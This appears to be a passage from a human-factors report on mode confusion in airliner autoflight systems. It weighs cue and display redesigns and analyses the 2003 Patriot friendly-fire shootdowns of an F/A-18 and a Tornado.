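Sound attracts attention from any direction, but pilots also need to hear the radio and each other. The professional pilots in the first Cranfield trial strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound. Pilots can also miss sounds. Wickens and colleagues mention that the crew of an airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1972 missed both the accidental disengagement of an autopilot function and the altitude alert that followed.

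Kearney and colleagues (2016) found that air traffic controllers reacted more slowly to a sound used for several kinds of event than to an alert that conveyed its meaning. A single chime for all mode changes would be ambiguous to pilots in the same way, and it would sound often. If surprises are anywhere near as rare as the rough figure of one in 2,200 mode changes, almost every chime would announce a change the pilot expected, and pilots would soon learn that the chime seldom matters. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, too short to measure this learning.

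Very noticeable visual cues can have a more immediate drawback. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* describes a test of five notification designs on a large air traffic control display. Colour, even when animated, attracted attention less well than movement, and people sometimes missed the colour notifications. Nobody missed a notification when a pulsating box or concentric circles marked the aircraft, or when the opacity of the background changed. However, the circles and the background change were intrusive and made people worse at their main task. The pulsating box had neither problem, so a cue can be strong without being disruptive.

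McFarlane (1999) found a similar trade-off in the timing of interruptions. People handled interruptions promptly when they had to deal with them at once, but they made more errors in the task they had left. When they could choose the moment, they were more accurate in continuous work but might deal with the interruption too late. A mode change near the ground probably justifies an immediate interruption, while one in cruise usually does not, even if both have the same label.

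### What US rules require of mode annunciation

US rules on how airliners indicate modes have become more demanding. The FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977), a rule no longer in force, required only that a flight director indicate its current mode. The current rule (FAA, 2022) covers the whole flight guidance system and also requires indications of armed modes, transitions and reversions. A reversion is an automatic change to another, usually more basic, mode. The rule also requires the system's controls, indications and alerts to be designed to minimise crew errors and confusion about the system's behaviour.

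The same rule requires a means of keeping the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range. One such means is an automatic mode change, like the one that took some of Sarter and Woods's pilots out of vertical speed mode when their airspeed drifted. The rule can therefore encourage indirect mode changes, which designers then have to make visible.

Not every mode change is an alert. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) standardised the definitions of three levels, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) sets out in a compilation of FAA guidance:

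| Alert level | Does the crew need to be aware of it? | Does the crew need to respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately |
| Caution | Immediately | Later |
| Advisory | Yes | Possibly, later |

A routine level-off needs none of these, while an unexpected change during an approach might justify a caution. As with the wristband, the line is hard to draw because the urgency of a change depends partly on what the pilot expects. The 2010 rule applies to new aircraft types and some design changes, so it did not require airlines to refit aircraft already in service.

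The U.S. Department of Transportation compilation also recommends placing annunciations that may need the crew's immediate awareness in the pilots' primary field of view. The FMA is already there, but pilots still miss changes on it. The rule on flight guidance systems sets no minimum share of mode changes that pilots must notice, though a regulator could cite the requirement to minimise confusion when asking a manufacturer for evidence.

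### How the cues compare

The tasks and participants in these experiments differed, so percentages in different rows of the table are not directly comparable.

| Cue | Comparison | Sample | Effect on detection | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist vibration, with or without the FMA | FMA alone | 21 flight instructors (Sklar and Sarter) | Nearly all changes noticed, against 83% | Missed when the arm was busy |
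| Brighter FMA, or a strip of light | Existing FMA | Instructor pilots (Nikolic and Sarter) | Higher, but many changes missed under heavy workload | Harder to notice among moving objects of similar colour |
| Green borders, five scenarios | Existing 777 display | 12 pilots and 8 engineers | Not reported; shorter looks and lower workload | Little benefit when workload was low |
| Green borders, one approach | Existing 777 display | 20 people with 40 to 11,000 flight hours (Li and colleagues) | 4.8 changes called out, against 3.5 | Possible distraction; tested only on video |
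| Stronger vibration on the back, during a burst of other vibration | The same without the burst | 20 students (Lu and Sarter) | 48–52% noticed, against 85–96% | Easily masked by other vibration |
| Coded flashes or finger vibrations | Small exclamation mark | 30 engineering students (Hameed and colleagues) | 99.2% noticed, against 83.3% | Full meaning read correctly in only 70.7% of cases |

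## Experiments on displays that show what the automation will do

The nine Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the label VNAV ALT and did nothing needed a display that clearly showed the aircraft would stay level at the descent point. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed clearer mode names, pictures of the path ahead and new control panels to show what the automation will do. Few of these designs have reached airliners, and the evidence that they reduce errors is uneven.

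### One label for several behaviours

In *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues (2001) listed everything that the VNAV mode can do in a NASA research version similar to those in airliners. In climb and cruise, a pilot can easily predict what pressing the VNAV button will do. In descent, the button can start any of six behaviours, and the system then switches among them without further input.

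On two common airliners, the pilot sees these pitch-mode labels for the six:

| What the aircraft does in descent | Boeing 757 | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the computed path | VNAV PATH | DES |
| Returns to the path from above, after starting down late | VNAV SPEED | DES |
| Converges on the path from below, after starting down early | VNAV SPEED | DES |
| Leaves the path because its speed has risen too far | VNAV SPEED | DES |
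| Descends in a holding pattern until the pilot ends it | VNAV SPEED | DES |
| Levels off at an altitude limit | VNAV ALT | ALT CST |

The 757 also shows VNAV PATH in level cruise. A second label beside it shows the thrust mode, but when the engines are controlling speed, both labels are the same in level cruise as in a descent along the path. VNAV PATH is accurate in both cases, because the aircraft is following its computed path whether that path is level or sloping down. To tell whether the aircraft is about to descend, a pilot has to know where the path bends. Late and early descents can also share both labels, although an aircraft that started down late may miss an altitude limit and one that started early has height to spare.

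This ambiguity matters most when a pilot tries to intervene. On the computed path, the autopilot holds the aircraft to a line fixed relative to the ground, like the radio beam that guides a landing. If a controller asks for a faster descent and the pilot extends the airbrakes, the aircraft stays on the line and only its speed or engine power changes. Several airline pilots described this behaviour to the researchers as "vertical speed mode", so they would have misunderstood what was holding the aircraft to its descent.

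Sherry and colleagues trace the problem to two broken design rules. Each control should start only one behaviour, and each behaviour should have its own display. The A320's thrust lever breaks the first rule. If a pilot abandons a landing above 100 feet, moving the lever fully forward selects an autothrust mode. Below 100 feet, the autothrust disengages and the same movement commands full power. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports a simulator test by Sarter and Woods in which only one of 18 pilots flew the manoeuvre from below 100 feet without exceeding the flap speed limit, and he did so by switching off all the automation. Five reached the aircraft's maximum operating speed near the ground.

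For VNAV, Sherry and colleagues suggest splitting the button. One set of controls would make the system take its altitude and speed targets from the flight plan, and a separate button would arm the capture of the computed path. The pilot would use an ordinary mode to return to the path. This would remove a good deal of software, but the pilot would have to make sure that the aircraft converged on the path. The change from armed to active would also remain an indirect mode change, of the kind that the crew of Flight 007 may have waited for in vain. The researchers also proposed a small screen on the button that names the behaviour it would start, and a unique FMA label for each behaviour. Only the labels were supported by test results.

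### Naming the behaviour in a descent

Those results come from *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998), which used the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, whose vertical navigation function is called PROF. The existing FMA shows the means of control. PITCH means the aircraft holds its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and IDLE means the engines are at idle. More than three behaviours share the pair PITCH and IDLE. The new "guidance FMA" replaces the pair with one name for what the aircraft is doing, such as CLIMB, CRUISE, DESCENT, EARLY DESCENT or LATE DESCENT.

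The difference is clearest in a descent with an indirect mode change. The sequence below is an illustration that combines the labels from Feary and colleagues with the mode logic that Sherry and colleagues describe:

| Stage | Existing FMA | Guidance FMA | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at cruise altitude | THRUST, HOLD | CRUISE | Holds altitude while the engines hold speed |
| Reaches the computed descent point | PROF | DESCENT | Follows the computed path down |
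| Speed rises too far above its target, and the system changes mode | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14,000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14,000 | Leaves the path, holds 340 knots with its nose and waits for the path to become shallower |
| Meets the path again | PROF | DESCENT | Follows the path |
| Reaches an altitude limit at 14,000 feet | THRUST, HOLD | DESCENT INTERMEDIATE LEVEL | Levels off |

The pilot doesn't command the change in the third row. It typically happens when the speed is about 20 knots above the target, and cockpit displays generally don't show this threshold. Both versions of the FMA change at that moment, but only the guidance FMA shows the reason.

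Suppose instead that a controller keeps the aircraft at cruise altitude beyond the descent point. When the crew starts down, the system selects a higher speed, about 10 knots below the aircraft's limit, to get back to the path quickly. The existing FMA shows "355 PITCH, IDLE 14,000", so only the number 355 distinguishes this case from the overspeed case. The guidance FMA shows LATE DESCENT. A pilot who reads that label can expect the aircraft to accelerate and knows that it may miss the next altitude limit.

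Feary and colleagues expect such names to help pilots predict the next mode too, because cruise normally follows climb and descent follows cruise. That works for the usual order of a flight, but DESCENT OVERSPEED departs from it. The guidance FMA displays the name of the new behaviour once it has begun, but does not warn that the speed is nearing the threshold.

The display also leaves out the PITCH and THRUST labels, which pilots use to see whether the nose or the engines are holding the speed. The crew at Bangalore missed a change from one to the other. Several pilots in the experiment were uneasy without the labels. Feary and colleagues reasoned that the behaviour's name already implies which is holding the speed, but they accepted that a later version could restore the labels with a small rearrangement.

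### Testing the guidance FMA

The researchers began by surveying MD-11 pilots at the cargo airline Federal Express and received 203 replies. Of these pilots, 43 per cent said the aircraft at least occasionally failed to make an altitude restriction in descent. Sherry and colleagues later cited the survey as evidence that pilots avoid vertical navigation when it gets difficult, reporting that 73 per cent used it in climb, 20 per cent in descent and 5 per cent in approach. Those figures count only the pilots who said they "always" used it. Including those who "usually" did raises them to 98, 91 and 31 per cent, so use drops sharply only in approach. The airline's procedures required pilots to stay in vertical navigation as long as possible.

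Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator without motion. One group used the existing FMA with no extra training. A second group also used the existing FMA, but took a laptop course of one and a half to two hours on vertical guidance the night before. The third group took the same course and used the guidance FMA. No group used the guidance FMA without the course, so the experiment cannot show whether the display's labels would help a pilot who had never studied them.

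The researchers stopped the simulator eight times. Each time, the pilots answered questions about what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after a stated change, and used sliding scales to build the FMA they expected to see next.

| Correct answers | Guidance FMA and course | Course only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the next FMA | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Current situation, all questions | 80% | 70% | 65% |
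| Current situation, the aircraft's behaviour | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| Next situation, all questions | 83% | 77% | 79% |
| Next situation, the target altitude | 96% | 79% | 64% |

The pilots with the guidance FMA did significantly better than the pilots with neither on the first two measures, the last measure and the question about current behaviour. The course alone made no statistically significant difference, but with about nine pilots in each group the study could easily have missed a useful effect, and a rise from 79 to 86 per cent would be worth having.

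Feary and colleagues acknowledge that the new display made some of the tasks easier. To build the next FMA, pilots with the new display picked one behaviour label, which counted twice, while the others had to pick two control modes. The new display also stayed lit during the stops and used the same behaviour names as the questionnaires. A pilot could therefore have answered the question about current behaviour by copying the label. Seventeen per cent of that group's answers were still wrong, so some of these pilots were not simply copying.

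Questions about the next situation are a fairer test, since the answer was not on the display. The overall score of 79 per cent for pilots with neither aid is probably a misprint. Feary and colleagues state that the course-only group outscored this group on every measure, yet the course-only group's overall score is 77. If the overall score is a plain average of the altitude, speed and behaviour questions, 79 would also mean that pilots with neither aid averaged about 87 per cent on speed and behaviour, against about 77 for pilots with the guidance FMA. That leaves the 32-point gain on the target altitude as the best evidence that the new display and the course together improved prediction. A mistake about the target altitude is serious, because the pilot may not notice that the aircraft is going to fly through an assigned altitude.

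The group with the new display also had the least experience on the aircraft, an average of 604 hours against 1,672 for the group with neither, which probably worked against the display. But the researchers asked everyone to stay in fully automatic mode, which excluded the switching between panel modes and the flight management computer where Sarter and Woods found the most trouble. The experiment properly compared pilots' understanding, but it measured their answers in a stationary simulator, not their errors in flying.

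### New control panels

Some designers concluded that better labels would not be enough unless the controls also changed. Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing proposed an autoflight interface designed from scratch. Rosenkrans reports that it had seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. Its labels described the aircraft's movement, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, so pilots did not have to remember rules for each mode.

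The panel described in Aviation Today had separate regions for direction, altitude and speed. Each region had buttons to choose a task, a knob to enter a value, and a display with the current target and the next one in the flight plan. A preview field showed a new entry before it took effect. Every control had one function. For a descent, the pilot would choose a purpose such as "normal", "early", "passenger comfort" or "emergency", whereas pilots today choose a technical mode such as vertical speed or flight path angle.

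Each region also showed whether it was "linked" to the flight plan or "unlinked" and following a value from the pilot. This addressed Sarter and Woods's finding that pilots lost track of targets in two places, the panel and the computer. A pilot told to level off early could see that altitude was no longer linked but the route still was.

Mumaw, Boorman and Prada evaluated the Boeing interface in a 2006 experiment. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), Mumaw wrote that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. His summary gives no figures and doesn't name the designs, and he worked on one of them himself, so it supports the approach but doesn't establish how much the Boeing interface helped.

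A Honeywell team took a different approach with its Cockpit Control Language, in which pilots build commands that resemble a controller's instructions. A pilot told to cross a point called Farmington above 23,000 feet presses a CROSS key and types the point's code. The system then offers the words that could come next, including ABOVE, and the finished command states what the aircraft will do. Victor Riley, who led the team and wrote the Aviation Today article, calls the interface "modeless".

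Ten pilots planned a route and then changed it as instructed, using both this language and a modern graphical planning tool. They finished in about half the time with the language, and one pilot could not complete the task with the graphical tool. Riley, who designed the language, reported these results, which measure speed and ease of use rather than mode errors. He also contrasts 15 minutes of training for the language with the hundreds of hours that pilots need to learn a conventional flight management system. The comparison is generous to his design, because those hours cover much more than entering test commands. Honeywell described the language to the journalist Guy Norris as "just a concept, not even a prototype", though the company was already demonstrating it to aircraft manufacturers.

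In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, from the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins replaced the panel with a touch-operated picture that also supplemented the FMA's text labels. The pilot selected a mode by touching its icon. Hutchins argued that reading a text label and working out what it implies is slow and fallible, while people recognise a difference in shape or position quickly and reliably, so two modes with different consequences should look different. He also wanted both pilots to have one picture that they could point at and discuss. NASA installed a working prototype in a research simulator, which showed that engineers could build such an interface but not how many errors pilots would make with it.

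### Pictures of the path ahead

Many of Sarter and Woods's Boeing 737 pilots could not visualise the path that vertical navigation was following. The obvious remedy is to draw the path, and engineers proposed this before most studies of mode confusion existed. *An Integrated Display for Vertical Situation Awareness in Commercial Transport Airplanes* (1986) argues for a side view of the flight. At the time, pilots had to collect the altitude, selected altitude, actual flight path angle and desired path from different parts of the cockpit and combine them mentally.

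A side view might prevent the kind of error described in a Boeing 757 captain's 2007 report, which Rosenkrans quotes. The crew had clearance for an approach, and the first officer set 6,100 feet and selected flight level change, a mode that descends to the set altitude regardless of any limits on the way. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet, just short of a point it had to cross no lower than 10,000, when the captain told him to pull up. Even a clear mode label might not reveal this problem, but a side view with both the limit and the predicted path would show the path passing below the limit.

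Feary and colleagues report that Crowther and colleagues (1994) gave pilots a computer-based course with a display of the vertical path, the current mode and predictions of later modes, and concluded that it improved their awareness of vertical modes. This result is better evidence for a training aid than for a cockpit display, because the pilots were studying the path without also flying. Sherry and colleagues mention several proposals for vertical displays and recommend them for showing the computed path. They treat the display as one part of the remedy, because a pilot also needs to know whether the autopilot is following the path or only trying to return to it.

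Pictorial displays can also have modes. Many navigation displays can put either north or the aircraft's direction of travel at the top. According to Aviation Today, confusion between the two may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways Airbus A310 in Nepal. After a missed landing, the crew meant to turn south but kept turning until the aircraft was heading north into the mountains. Investigators asked for a clearer indication of which direction was at the top of the map.

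### The interpreter display

By 2021 Mumaw had stopped expecting manufacturers to replace the autoflight interface, which is why his title refers to a Plan B. He proposed an extra display that airlines could add to existing cockpits without changing the panel, the FMA or the mode logic. This "interpreter" uses simple graphics to show what the autoflight system is actually doing and what it will do next, two of the things Wiener most often heard pilots ask about.

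Pilots can ignore a display like this without losing anything they had before, so it should not upset their habits as much as new labels would. It also keeps the PITCH and THRUST labels that some of Feary's pilots missed. But it gives pilots one more thing to look at, and the 747 pilots already spent only 2.5 per cent of their looking time on the FMA. It would help most if they looked at it instead of several other instruments. It also has to predict the next mode change correctly, which the autoflight logic can make difficult.

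NASA paid for the evaluation, and Mumaw credits a University of Iowa laboratory and staff at NASA's Langley Research Center with helping to build and test the prototype. He describes the evaluation as initial, so it is too early to conclude that the interpreter reduces errors in flight, although earlier tests of behaviour labels give some reason to expect that it would improve understanding.

### Why airliners have changed so little

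According to Mumaw, the faults of the autoflight interface have been well known for decades and several redesigns worked, but the newest airliners still have nearly the old interface. He blames economics, specifically common type ratings, certification risk and training costs.

A type rating is a pilot's qualification to fly a particular kind of aircraft. If a new version shares its rating with an older one, an airline can use the same pilots on both with little extra training, which makes the new version cheaper to introduce. A different autoflight panel could put the shared rating in doubt. It would also need approval from regulators who have approved nothing like it before, and a failure late in development could delay the whole aircraft. The manufacturer and the airline would bear these costs immediately, but no individual airline could easily see the benefit, which is a reduction in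 rare accidents.

Regulation has not overcome this resistance. In April 2006, a US rule requiring flight guidance systems to minimise crew confusion replaced standards from 1964 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). Fifteen years later, Mumaw found that the interfaces had barely changed. The rule sets no measurable limit on confusion, so manufacturers have little reason to abandon designs that regulators already accept.

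Safety is also a reasonable argument for leaving familiar interfaces alone. Pilots who move between old and new aircraft might apply the habits of one to the other, and the FAA's 1996 review had already identified differences in modes between aircraft types as a cause of problems. Any new design may have flaws that appear only in service, as the MD-80's did. Some of the Federal Express pilots said surprises had become rarer as the software matured and they gained experience, and several had no problem with the existing FMA. About three quarters of all the pilots surveyed wanted more training in how to read it, which suggests that training might achieve much of what a redesign would, with less disruption.

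The case for training is strongest for aircraft already in service. Sherry and colleagues concluded that training was the only way to deal with the ambiguous labels on these aircraft, although Mumaw's add-on display offers an alternative. Boeing pursued both approaches. In 2000 Mumaw presented a programme with recommendations on pilots' knowledge and monitoring, and on the design of the interface and its functions.

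Airlines have often not provided the training, though. Hutchins reported that United Airlines did not teach vertical navigation in its training centre because it considered the function too complex, and left pilots to learn it on the line. Many of Boeing's customers asked it not to teach the function to their crews. Southwest Airlines put metal covers over the vertical and lateral navigation switches on its 737s so that crews could not use them. The MD-88 manual listed four ways to climb, in which Hutchins counted eleven combinations of modes. If airlines find it too expensive to teach the old interface properly, the cost of retraining is a weaker reason for keeping it.

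Some evidence suggests that experienced pilots would not struggle with new labels. Feary's pilots had flown the MD-11 for hundreds of hours with the old FMA, and after a course of no more than about two hours they answered questions better with the new one than their colleagues did with the old one. However, they answered with the simulator stopped, and old habits are most likely to return under time pressure. A manufacturer could settle the point by comparing pilots' errors during their first months on each interface, with the same amount of training for both groups. That comparison would be more useful than another preference survey, since most pilots who tried the guidance FMA already said they wanted it on the MD-11.

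On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *Boeing's new cockpit design* points out that Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training on differences from earlier 737s, and that no display showed when it activated. Pilots who knew earlier 737s well could not have learned from the cockpit that the MAX would behave differently.

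The same commentary reprints a trade article on what Boeing is now designing, written after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in 2024. Boeing's new principle, "explainable automation", is that pilots should be able to trace, understand and override every automated action. Its displays are meant to combine several sensors into one picture of the aircraft's condition and give fewer warnings, each with a reason. The article describes plans and reports no trials with pilots. JDA cautions that pilots check one source against another, so a combined display also has to show which sensors it used and what to do if it is wrong. This fits the eye-tracking results, in which pilots trusted altitude and airspeed more than mode labels.

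## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and other evidence from weapons in service

A pilot who misreads a mode label can often catch the mistake from the altitude or airspeed. An air-defence crew usually sees its target only as a symbol on a screen, so the first sign of a misread engagement mode may be a missile launch. Few such cases are public. In the best known, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

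### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and a battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The computer turns radar detections into tracks and classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The next step depends on whether the battery is in semi-automatic or automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot inherited its automatic mode from an older system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the firing logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once its operators approved, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, which made sense for intercepting warheads at the edge of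 space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where the computer is more likely to misclassify a track. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised operators not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to direct each engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it very confident in automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automating air-defence command and control. He also urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but they did not act on his advice.

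### One order with two meanings

The F/A-18 case began with a precaution taken after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003. Commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any further engagement. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but no missile could be fired until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Less than two weeks later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare for a possible engagement. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

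The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which turns on its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an aircraft.

The effect of the director's order depended on a setting that the order did not mention:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready | Effect of ordering launchers to ready when the system reports a hostile missile |
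|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No missile can leave | A missile leaves if an operator authorises it | The battery is prepared and waits for an operator |
| Automatic | No missile can leave | A missile leaves unless an operator stops it | The battery fires |

While the launchers are on standby, a battery holds fire in both modes, so the crew cannot tell from its behaviour which one is active. Degani's cruise control had a similar flaw. The order to ready also triggers no launch in automatic mode if no hostile track is present, so a director could give it several times without learning that it can amount to an order to fire.

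If Hawley's account is right, this was a mode error, because the order would have been correct in semi-automatic mode. Unlike in the Bangalore crash and most of the other cockpit cases, the engagement mode did not change. The launchers changed state on a direct command. Automatic mode with the launchers on standby works like an armed mode, and the director supplied the missing condition without realising it.

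The people involved were also in different places. The director gave the order at the battalion, while the engagement mode was a setting of the batteries under its command. A battery crew that knew it was in automatic mode could reasonably have understood the order as permission to fire. Two pilots can also disagree about the mode, but they sit side by side and look at the same labels.

If "automatic mode for ballistic missiles" means that the automatic setting applied only to tracks the computer classed as ballistic missiles, then that classification determined whether the system needed a person's consent. An operator who trusted that a person would always decide about aircraft would be right only as long as the computer recognised them as aircraft.

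### What Central Command said happened

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary of its investigation released in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile aimed at the battery and the unit the battery was defending. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

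| | Hawley | Central Command, as reported by the Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| What operators saw | A false ballistic missile track | An F/A-18 that they mistook for a missile |
| The command centre's order | Bring the launchers to ready | Launch two missiles |
| Purpose of the order | To prepare | To stop a missile they believed threatened US forces |
| Role of automatic mode | Turned the order into a launch | Not mentioned |
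| Consequences | An Army board recommended reprimanding the director | No disciplinary action |

The last row is not necessarily a contradiction, because the Army could have declined to follow the board's recommendation. The commander of Central Command had also asked for a review of the findings before their release.

Interference between radars might reconcile the two descriptions of the track. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks. If that happened here, the radars following the F/A-18 produced a track that looked like a missile, and both batteries could have seen one. The second battery's report would then have added little evidence, because the same fault could have produced both tracks. One of Ding's two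 sources for this explanation is a 2004 analysis by Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in its title as "an informed guess".

The two versions of the order are harder to reconcile. If the centre deliberately ordered a launch, its operators mistook the target but understood the mode, and the case is not a mode error. Central Command may have been describing the order by its effect, since bringing the launchers to ready was in practice an order to engage. Hawley quotes the words of the order, and his team read documents from the boards of inquiry in 2004. But he wrote *Patriot Wars* fourteen years after the event, and the case bore out a warning he had given in 1992. His version is more specific, so it is probably closer to what the director said, but he is also the main source for the claim that the director did not intend to fire.

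### What the public record cannot settle

The boards' reports are classified, so the public cannot check several points. Hawley leaves open whether the director never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode or knew but forgot under pressure. Neither his account nor the Post's establishes what the battalion's screens showed about each battery's mode, how much time passed between the order and the launch, or whether anyone tried to stop the engagement.

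Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. The Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not done so, and it found that enough evidence to justify an abort was available after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He may be right, but judging that would require knowing when the evidence became available, which is not public. A director who had not meant to fire would also have needed time to understand why a missile was in the air.

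It is also uncertain whether semi-automatic mode would have saved the pilot. If Central Command is right about how confident the operators had become, somebody might have authorised the shot within seconds. Its spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot batteries had held fire on six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. But the second battery thought it was tracking a missile aimed at itself, which was a strong reason to shoot. Having to authorise the shot would still have given the operators a chance to query the track, and a false track might have disappeared in the meantime. Hawley's account supports the claim that a mode error caused the launch, but it does not prove that the pilot would have lived without that error.

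### The Tornado and the word "autonomous"

The Tornado shootdown was a different kind of failure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft and killed both crew members shortly before 3 a.m. local time, as they were returning to their base in Kuwait. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so would threaten the battery itself. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister reporting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, named this misidentification as the immediate cause and said several other factors had contributed.

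One of those factors was the aircraft's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio query and marked the Tornado as friendly. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the inquiry suspected that the transponder had lost power, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working normally. The aircrew were therefore probably wrong about the state of their own equipment, though not about a mode. The inquiry also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and the crew's training.

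US officials put more weight on the transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. A silent transponder explains why the battery did not recognise a friendly aircraft. The British findings also cover why the computer classed a fighter-bomber as a missile, which the transponder's failure does not explain.

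The battery was also out of contact with the rest of the air-defence network, because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. According to a second FlightGlobal article (2004), the battery's newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

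Reports describe this battery as operating in "autonomous" mode, meaning that it was unconnected and had to act on its own information, not that it fired by itself. Whether a battery is connected does not determine whether it is in automatic or semi-automatic mode. SpaceNews uses "autonomy" to mean the system acting with less human control when it reports a Pentagon advisory panel's conclusion that Patriot systems in Iraq had been given too much of it and that operators should have had a greater part in choosing targets. Readers who confuse the two senses may take the Tornado case as proof that the machine decided alone.

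The Tornado battery's engagement mode is less clear. Hawley writes that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode after the shootdown, which suggests that they were already in it. But an early press report, FlightGlobal's *First three aircraft losses*, says that an operator started the engagement and then realised that other sensor data did not support the classification. The article drew on reports from the Tornado's base and appeared before the inquiries. In both versions the crew believed it was shooting at a missile, so the evidence is strong for misclassification but weak for mode confusion.

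### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the two shootdowns had become almost inevitable. He worried that operators lacked vigilance and had what he called "absolute trust in automation". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarises the resulting study. Over the summer and autumn the researchers read board of inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

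US Patriot units had carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That is a troubling record, but with so few engagements the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent is a share of engagements, so it does not give the risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a battery. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because he includes a US F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. No Patriot missile was launched then, so the Army's figure is the better measure of mistaken shots.

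Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to a series of decisions. Designers had automated functions without working out what would be left for operators to do, or whether people could reasonably do it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the training and procedures did not warn crews about it. After the Gulf War, the Patriot community emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Training was mostly drills, and the Army tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in both the battery and the battalion. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

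The study explains how a crew could come to accept a false track without questioning it. It gives much less information about whether anyone misunderstood the engagement mode, because Vane did not want another detailed analysis of the incidents and the researchers did not attempt a step-by-step account of what the operators did. The order to bring the launchers to ready appears in Hawley's 2017 paper. The 2007 study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the claim of a mode error.

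### The Defense Science Board's advice and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, published an unclassified summary of its report on Patriot in January 2005. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the board called the system a "substantial success" in the war. But the board found that the systems for identifying aircraft had performed poorly and that crews could not combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. It recommended moving Patriot towards operation with a person in the loop, giving operators awareness and control of the engagement process, and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

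Before any of these reports came out, the Air Force responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule should prevent a misunderstood order within a battalion from causing a launch, if crews keep their launchers or engagement mode in a state that cannot fire. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

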